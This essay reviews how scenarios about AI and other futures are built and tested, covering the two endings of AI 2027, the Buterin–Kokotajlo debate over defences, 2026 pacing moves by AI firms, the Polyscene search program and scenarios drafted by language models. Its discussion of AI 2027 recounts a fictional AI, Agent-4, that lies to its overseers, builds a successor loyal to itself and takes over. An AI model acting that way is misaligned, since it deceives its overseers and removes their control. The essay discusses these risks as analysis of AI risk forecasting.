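In *AI 2027*, the new committee has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing sides would turn one ending into the other.

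After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to itself. In November, China offers major concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, and most Americans support negotiating, but the President refuses because the US is winning. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people could have kept control. In 2030, AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

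If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in several dozen outside experts. They catch Agent-4 lying, and the company shuts it down, then builds models whose reasoning people can read. The President merges the computing power of five rival companies into OpenBrain. Humans stay in control of the AI, but only a very small group of them.

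The two endings therefore include both a failed response and a successful one, which is much better than including only the failure. But they start from the same facts, and the only reasons given for the vote to slow down, public pressure and the members' own fears, are also present in the other ending. The scenario also gives no probability for the vote, so a reader can't calculate an overall risk as in the 28% example. The writers explain that they wrote the ending with continued racing first because they found it more plausible, and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome. They prefer the decision to slow down but do not recommend that ending as a plan.

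### Does everyone else stand still?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, published the most detailed criticism on this point in July 2025. Kokotajlo (2025) reprinted it with a reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin argues that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers in the scenario while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. Yet the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put air filters and virus sensors in buildings.

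He gives rough numbers for airborne diseases. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A disease that normally passes from each patient to 15 others would then pass to fewer than one on average, and die out. He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. He expects AI to help defenders find software flaws before release, and says people could have their own AI check what another AI tells them.

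Buterin thinks a biological war waged by AI would still be extremely dangerous, and he does not promise that people would win. But he thinks a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter an AI from attacking. His defences also depend on local authorities that the hostile AI does not control.

Kokotajlo's main reply is that nobody independent would be left to build the defences. He imagines that during 2028 the leading companies and their AI buy up, join with or crush their competitors. New technology keeps arriving, but nearly all of it comes from AI systems working towards the wrong goals. Those systems could fund many impressive safety projects while neglecting the few that would stop them.

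Tom Davidson, another commenter, suggested that OpenBrain's staff could catch this by asking human experts and the AI for separate lists of the 50 best defensive projects, and becoming suspicious if the AI missed a great idea. Kokotajlo answered that a few worried employees could not convince everyone else. When Lukas Finnveden objected that the whole company might insist, Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different, but said he had imagined leaders who trusted their AI.

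These replies explain the later part of the story better than the earlier part. Nobody resists once an AI has deceived the government and advises most of its senior officials, which is easy to understand. But the takeover of all the competitors, which Kokotajlo acknowledges is not in the scenario, needs its own explanation, because competition authorities and foreign governments would have to allow it. In July 2027, the US government also comes to believe that terrorists with a stolen copy of OpenBrain's public model might be able to destroy civilisation, yet the story does not show the government spending anything on protection against engineered diseases.

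Real governments might also neglect preventive defences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out in the same discussion that even COVID-19 had not led to massive investment in them. That would be a good explanation to include in the scenario.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative of a few pages, with a branching point and a story that continues to about 2035. He expected Buterin to have trouble explaining who builds the defences, and when. This is a good demand to make of a critic, and it applies equally to AI 2027. The AI Futures Project later changed one of the disputed assumptions. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain. This gives other companies a larger role, though Finnveden had already warned that several AI systems with bad goals might cooperate against people.

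### Leaving a government out on purpose

The UK Government Office for Science's five scenarios for 2030 also omit a response, but deliberately. They all assume no policy intervention by the UK government, so that departments can use them to test policies.

A scenario used to test a proposed law should leave out similar laws, for the same reason that a drug trial needs patients who do not take the drug. Suppose the risk of some harm is 60% if AI developers do not need a licence and 20% if they do. Testing the licence against a scenario without one shows the full benefit of 40 percentage points. If the scenario already included a similar law, its risk would be 20% from the start and the licence would seem almost useless. Officials also could not tell which results came from their own proposal.

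The scenarios leave out new government policy, which also makes them misleading as forecasts. The UK government will almost certainly do something about AI before 2030, partly because it is using these scenarios to decide what to do. If a newspaper reported "Transformation Economy", in which AI replaces many workers, as what the government expects, the report would omit any retraining, tax or benefits policy that ministers introduced in response.

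The office guards against this reading by calling the scenarios tools instead of predictions, giving no likelihoods, and adding that better futures are possible with the right intervention. But it hopes that departments will use the set as a shared baseline, and many readers associate "baseline" with the expected future. A label such as "without new UK policy" on every chart would help, because charts often circulate without the introduction.

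The omission matters more for some outcomes than for others, because British policy could do a lot about unemployment in Britain but much less about whether an American company loses control of its AI. Other governments do respond in the scenarios, and it is not always clear whether Britain is responding too. For example, "Augmented Growth" includes international security standards, which British ministers would presumably have to help negotiate or at least adopt.

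### What companies and governments did in 2026

Events in 2026 offer some evidence about how people respond to powerful AI. In the summer, employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about being able to pace AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to control the rate of progress. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the speed of recent advances was one of two things that had persuaded him.

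Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The US and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and their presidents discussed AI in November. President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary described an agreement on human control of military decisions, but Voice of America noted that it did not appear in any written statement.

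On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei also promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. OpenAI also wants to pace development (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

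All this counts against a scenario in which nobody reacts. In *AI 2027*, no company slows its research out of caution before the committee's vote in October 2027, and China's request for a treaty fails. Real companies started to hold back about a year earlier, and the US and Chinese governments were at least talking.

The size of the responses is less encouraging. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its competitors do not have to wait.

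The estimate may be too low, since Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027* and wants a much longer slowdown. Even if it were ten times too low, the delay would gain less than five weeks, whereas Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. A short delay could still have a larger effect if it made it easier for other companies or governments to follow.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about the 14-day wait. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic's models would need six more generations to reach the level he fears, in which case the six waiting periods would add 84 days.

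Amodei calls the wait a first small step and an experiment, and rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. The disagreement is partly about how much more time safety research needs. Several small delays might be enough if it needs only a few months, but they would make almost no difference if it needs a decade.

### No response, a late one and an inadequate one

It helps to separate three kinds of failure, because a scenario writer who asks only whether people respond will miss most of this dispute. An actor may do nothing. It may do something that would have worked earlier, as when rival companies in *AI 2027* ask for regulation in July 2027. Or it may act in time but do too little, or the wrong thing, as when OpenBrain applies quick fixes to Agent-4.

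The earlier calculation changes a great deal when it allows for these differences:

| Response | Chance | Risk of disaster | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| In time and adequate | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Late | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Inadequate | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| None | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Total | 100% | | 41% |

People still respond 80% of the time, but the risk is now 41% instead of 28%. Someone who corrects for sleepwalk bias by assuming that every response works will therefore be too optimistic.

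The events of 2026 fall into different rows depending on the danger in question. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been a fully adequate response to that model's faults, but it did little to slow the industry, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic's delay came before the dangers it is meant to reduce, so it is probably not late, but it is inadequate by Lifland's estimate. It is too early to classify the US-China talks, because they have not produced published commitments that anyone could check.

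Published scenarios may themselves prompt responses. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President Vance. If the scenario made officials more cautious, and this helped prevent the disaster it describes, its own influence would be part of the reason the forecast was wrong. Nobody has measured whether it had this effect.

### A test for each actor

Readers can look for missing responses by asking what each actor knows, wants and can do at each important step, and comparing the answers with what the actor does in the story. This check should also cover actors that the writer has forgotten but that could change the outcome.

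This table applies the test to November 2027 in the ending of *AI 2027* where the race continues:

| Actor | Knows | Wants | Can do | Does in the story | Is this explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US President | China is behind, and the warning signs have gone | To beat China | Accept a treaty or refuse | Refuses | Yes |
| Chinese government | It is losing, and its own experts fear that AI is unsafe | A pause | Offer concessions, threaten Taiwan, go to war | Offers concessions, then keeps racing | Partly |
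| European governments | What the whistleblower revealed | A pause, as of October | Fund defences, restrict exports of chip-making machines | Nothing described | No |
| OpenBrain's worried researchers | The fixes may not have worked | To stop using Agent-4 | Go to Congress or the press | Write internal memos | Partly |
| American public | What the press reports | Negotiations | Protest, vote in November 2028 | Supports negotiations, without effect | Yes |

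The public's failure to respond is easy to believe, because the next presidential election comes almost a year after people have lost their last good chance of controlling AI. China's behaviour is harder to follow. In the slowdown ending, its leaders consider going to war if they can't get a mutual slowdown. In the race ending, they are desperate for one and the US refuses, but the story does not mention war as an option until both countries have built new weapons. There may be a good reason for the difference, but AI 2027 would need to give it.

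Europe is the clearest gap in AI 2027. In October its leaders accuse the US of creating a rogue AI, and then they play almost no part. Restricting chip-making machines would take effect slowly, since it would not affect the chips OpenBrain already has, so a European response might well fail. The scenario could include that failed response in two sentences.

Actors can plausibly fail to respond even when a scenario doesn't explain why. People can be confused, badly organised or unwilling to believe what they see. The Titanic's crew knew the ship was sinking and wanted to save the passengers, but they still launched lifeboats with empty places. If a scenario depends on confusion, though, the writer should say who is confused and why it lasts, so that readers can judge whether that is plausible. Where more than one action would make sense, the writer can add a branch for each, with a rough probability.

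Hopeful scenarios should pass the same test. The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the US and China agree to a verified slowdown, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives only in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Readers should ask what each government would know about the other's hidden data centres, why it would still want the deal if it took the lead, and whether it could stop a company that broke the rules. Kokotajlo explains in a Lawfare podcast that he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

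## Encoding the criteria in software

A reader who checks the actors in a scenario compares what each one wants with what it does. A computer can do part of this check if someone first encodes the actors' goals and possible actions. Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program, Polyscene, that includes such a check and turns all five of Ian Wilson's criteria into rules. It searches every sequence of events that an analyst's model allows, up to a maximum number of events called the budget, and keeps those that meet the criteria.

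### What the analyst enters

The running example is a simplified version of Shell's oil scenarios, set in 1972. It has a cartel of oil producers, a country that imports oil, the importer's ally, and a neighbour hostile to the ally. At the start, the cartel acts together, the region is at peace, and the importer has a normal capacity to withstand economic harm. Five events are possible.

| Event | What must be true first | What changes |
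|---|---|---|
| War breaks out | The ally and its neighbour are hostile | The region is at war |
| The importer resupplies its ally | The region is at war | The ally has supplies |
| The cartel imposes an embargo | The importer has resupplied its ally, and the cartel is united | The importer's capacity falls by one level |
| The cartel splits | The cartel is united | The cartel is divided |
| The importer's economy grows | The cartel is divided | The importer's capacity rises by one level |

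The war and the split happen without anyone deciding on them, but the other events need an actor with a goal. The importer wants its ally resupplied and its own capacity high, and the cartel wants an embargo.

The analyst also enters the organisation's concern (the importer's capacity), the factors that distinguish the futures (whether the cartel is united and whether there is a war), and the outcome the organisation expects (a united cartel and peace).

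### The five rules

- **Consistency:** no story may break a stated rule of the subject. Here, an embargo can last only while the cartel is united, so "war, resupply, embargo, split" fails.
- **Relevance:** at least one concern must end up different from how it started. "War, resupply" fails because the importer's capacity is still normal, even though a war has broken out.
- **Challenge:** the outcome must differ from the expected one on at least one factor.
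- **Plausibility:** every action must serve its actor, answer something done to that actor, or lead to a later action that does. Events must also connect, and nobody may act from a situation that has already occurred in the story.
- **Differentiation:** the set has one scenario for each distinct outcome, however many stories lead there.

The program gives each actor a score and uses it to check whether an action serves the actor that takes it. The importer gets one point for each level of capacity and another if its ally has supplies. Resupplying the ally raises the importer's score from 1 to 2. The cartel's embargo lowers the importer's score back to 1 but raises the cartel's own from 0 to 1.

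With at most three events, the model allows 14 stories, including the one in which nothing happens. Ten fail because they contain a war or a split that leads to no later action. Two more, "nothing happens" and "war, resupply", fail because they leave the importer's capacity unchanged. The remaining two, "war, resupply, embargo" and "split, growth", correspond to Shell's scenarios of disruption and continuity. Allowing a fourth event makes a third outcome possible, a divided cartel in a region at war. The same four events can lead to it in several orders, and the program keeps one.

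Abdelwahed and colleagues based the events on the 1973 embargo, so the example explains the rules but does not show that an analyst in 1972 would have found that future. The result also depends on small details. If the analyst had not entered the cartel's goal, the embargo would have served nobody's goals, and the program would have rejected the disruption scenario as implausible.

Some of the rules are also narrower than the criteria they stand for. Relevance depends only on how a story ends, so a shortage that seriously harms a company but is over by the last event does not count. In the trials described below, the expected outcome was the starting position, so the challenge rule excluded only futures in which no factor had changed. A company such as Fazer, which listed 15 assumptions its managers shared, could enter a more demanding expected outcome.

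The plausibility rule covers what actors do but not what they fail to do. The largely inactive European governments in *AI 2027* would pass.

### Six countries and eight outcomes

The larger trial covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Its model has 65 kinds of event, from public statements to military attacks. A script set the starting position for 1 January 2021 from a database of the previous week's news, classing each pair of countries as neutral, tense, hostile or in conflict. Each of the 15 pairs was a factor with two values, at war or not at war, which gives 2^15 = 32,768 possible outcomes.

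With a budget of five events, the program found eight outcomes, five with one war and three with two. Five pairs were at war in at least one outcome: Iran and Israel, Iran and Ukraine, Iran and the US, Russia and Ukraine, and Russia and the US. By January 2026, three of those pairs had fought. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Iran and Israel exchanged strikes in 2024 and 2025, and the US and Iran did so in June 2025. None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in every outcome had gone to war by then.

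The set included all three wars, but this kind of hit rate doesn't limit how many wrong candidates a set can contain. A set with a war between every pair would also have included all three, along with 12 that never happened. Raising the budget also never removes a hit, because any story that fits into five events also fits into seven. The number of outcomes rose from five with a budget of four to 11 with a budget of seven.

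| Way of choosing pairs | Pairs chosen | Wars found | Wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Five pairs at random | 5 | 1 on average | 4 on average |
| Every pair that started tense or hostile | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Polyscene with a budget of five | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The starting position already showed which seven pairs of countries were tense or hostile, so a fair baseline is to choose five of those seven at random. This would include all three wars 29% of the time (6 of 21 choices), compared with 2.2% (66 of 3,003) when choosing five from all the pairs. The search itself only removed two of the seven, China with the US and Russia with Israel, and two correct removals are not much evidence.

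A list of five pairs written by regional experts in January 2021 would be an even fairer baseline. The experts could easily have thought of Iran and the US without a program, since Abdelwahed and colleagues had used those countries in January 2020 as an example of a pair at war when they set the thresholds for reading the news. The six countries were also chosen after all three wars had happened. A proper test would fix the rules first, run them on many dates and groups of countries, including groups that stayed at peace, and count the wrong candidates as well as the correct ones.

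The result is weaker if whole outcomes have to match events. Each outcome specifies which pairs are at war and which are at peace. Only one of the eight, a war between Russia and Ukraine alone, ever matched. Whenever Iran was fighting Israel or the US, Russia and Ukraine were also at war.

A scenario set is supposed to include futures that don't happen, so the two wrong pairs are not failures in themselves, and for the same reason the three hits are not much of a success. Abdelwahed and colleagues present the comparison as an illustration rather than a standalone test, and it can't support much more than that.

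The stories are also less convincing than the outcomes. In the scenario that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support. This breaks none of the rules, even though the starting position lists Iran as hostile to Ukraine.

### The factories that stopped

The shipping trials covered the Suez and Panama canals, the port of Baltimore and the Strait of Hormuz. In the Suez version, a European manufacturer wants to know how a disruption could affect its stock of parts from Asia. The factors are whether the canal is closed, whether container ships take another route, and whether the manufacturer stops a production line. The program found three outcomes: the canal closed, the ships diverted, or both. The manufacturer keeps its production lines running in all three.

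Two of these outcomes occurred. In March 2021 the container ship Ever Given blocked the canal for six days, and some ships went around Africa. Abdelwahed and colleagues do not count this as a success, because they had used it to set their thresholds. From December 2023, attacks on ships led container lines to avoid the Red Sea while the canal stayed open. But the three outcomes cover every case with a closure, a diversion or both and no factory stoppage, so any such disruption would have matched one of them.

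The set did not include a production stoppage, the outcome that would have mattered most to the manufacturer. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants because the diversions had delayed parts and materials. In the model, a production line stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which exceeds the limit of five events. Even raising the limit to seven produced no further outcomes for Suez.

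This happens because every event uses one unit of the budget, whether it is a late delivery or an air strike. Israel and Iran can go to war in two events, but it takes more than seven for a factory to run out of parts. The budget therefore favours sudden disasters over slow ones. This would be a serious fault in a set about AI, because a gradual handover of decisions consists of many small steps. Letting events use different amounts of the budget, which Abdelwahed and colleagues leave for future work, might reduce the problem.

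Keeping one story per outcome can also mislead readers. In the Suez diversion scenario, something blocks the canal, ships go around Africa, and the authorities clear the canal. In reality, attacks kept ships away for at least two years. The model includes attacks on ships, but the program shows only the first story it finds for each outcome. A manufacturer that planned around the blockage story might have prepared for a short delay.

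### What the analyst gains and still has to do

The search through the six-country model took 8.4 seconds on a laptop, and each shipping search took less than a tenth of a second. An analyst can therefore repeat the searches whenever the news changes, which would be impractical with a workshop.

The search is also exhaustive, so if China is at peace in every scenario, the rules allow no story of five or fewer events that leads to a Chinese war. The analyst can then switch off one rule at a time to find out which one prevents it. The Centre for Future Generations could have used a tool like this to see which futures each of its four exclusions removed.

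But someone still has to write the events, their conditions, the goals and the rules. Abdelwahed and colleagues could follow an existing list of event types for the conflict model. They had none for shipping, so they assembled 17 event types from five sources and decided on the conditions and effects themselves. Errors in the starting position carry over into every scenario. When the team checked their method on news from 2020, for instance, it classed India and China as neutral because talks dominated that week's coverage.

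The rules that make a story believable can also exclude surprises. In the conflict model, a country can go to war only after coercion between the two sides, and it can coerce only countries with which it has some tie or earlier contact. These rules are sensible for most wars, but they make an attack without warning impossible.

The search cannot find anything the analyst left out, such as the railway missing from the Panama model. Suppose the department considering a licence for AI developers built such a model but did not think of an employee leaking a closed AI model. No search, however large, would find a future in which that happens. Officials who know the search was exhaustive might trust its results more than those of a workshop that overlooked the same possibility.

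### IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor

*IBM Scenario Planning Advisor* (Sohrabi, Katz and colleagues, 2019) describes an IBM tool that finds chains of events by computer. Experts draw maps of causes and consequences, such as high inflation leading to a weaker currency, and rate the likelihood and impact of each link as low, medium or high. The program converts these ratings into numerical penalties. It then searches for the chains with the lowest total penalty that explain current news and end in a consequence for the business, and groups similar chains into three to six scenarios.

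IBM's approach penalizes likely links less, which gives familiar futures an advantage. This suits a manager with little time, but it can exclude an unlikely scenario that deserves attention. Polyscene separates plausibility from probability more clearly because it does not rank stories by likelihood.

One risk expert, working with an assistant and consulting others, took three months to draw the maps. Business teams at IBM reported that about 80% of the scenarios had implications that affected their business. This figure has limited value because every chain is designed to end in a business implication, and nobody collected detailed feedback on individual scenarios.

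A later version uses a language model to extract causes and effects from documents, with questions such as "What causes X?". In a second paper with the same main title, Feblowitz, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2021) report a client's estimate that the tool could produce a map and ten scenarios in about 11 hours, compared with about 3,800 hours of human work. The saving is large even if the estimate is far too generous, but it does not show that the scenarios were as good as those people would have written.

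### Scenarios drafted by language models

A language model can also write scenarios directly, without a map or a list of events. *The Time Machine* describes a tool based on GPT-4, tested in six trials with 222 participants. With suitable prompts, more than 70% of its scenarios could start a discussion, and more than half contained new ideas. In *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026), experts could not tell these older models' scenarios from human ones. However, the models hardly distinguished between near and distant futures, a weakness that matters for planning.

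Abdelwahed and colleagues' criticism that stories by language models are often inconsistent cites a 2024 paper and is now partly out of date. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for long stories and had another model look for contradictions. GPT-5 averaged 0.09 contradictions per story of about 9,000 words, or roughly one in every 11 stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.37. Both models are more than a year old, and most scenarios are much shorter than these stories. Long texts can still become inconsistent, and *ConWriter* (2026) adds a memory and a step that repairs contradictions.

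These tests mostly check whether a story is consistent with itself. A language model could write a coherent account of an embargo by a divided cartel, but Polyscene would reject it because it breaks a rule about how embargoes work. Anyone who relies on a language model alone must know the subject well enough to notice such an error.

Lack of variety is a bigger problem. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) compared short stories by people and ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They took one story and checked which of two others written from the same prompt, one by a person and one by a model, was closer to it. When a model had written the first story, the person's story was closer only 9 to 17% of the time. Even when a person had written the first story, the other person's was closer only 31% of the time. The models seem to converge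 on an average story. Telling them what to avoid or making their word choices more random did little to help.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises research showing that when people use a model for ideas, their stories are rated more creative individually but are more alike as a set. A checklist that scores scenarios individually could therefore record an improvement while the set became less diverse.

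More varied scenarios are not always more useful. Soleimani (2025), in *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, asked two models for severe economic scenarios for the G7 countries. GPT-5.6-luna's figures were consistent but stayed close to the severity suggested in the prompt. Without that suggestion, its recessions were 1.6 percentage points milder. The figures from Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, varied four to seven times as much, but in 90% of cases they contradicted the changes the model had stated, so some of the variety was probably error. Soleimani recommends that people set the severity and use the model to write the story around it.

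Planners could divide the work similarly with Polyscene. A language model could suggest events and goals, people could correct them, and the program could search for outcomes. The language model could then turn each sequence of events into readable prose. The differences between scenarios would come from the search, so the model's tendency to repeat itself would do less harm. Ross and Ross already combine a simulated expert panel with a formal check in this way, using cross-impact balance.

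The events a language model suggests would still tend to be obvious. A model asked what a shipping company can do when a canal runs low on water might well mention railways, and that alone would have filled the gap in the Panama model. For less obvious events, planners would do better to ask several people with different experience before showing anyone the language model's list.
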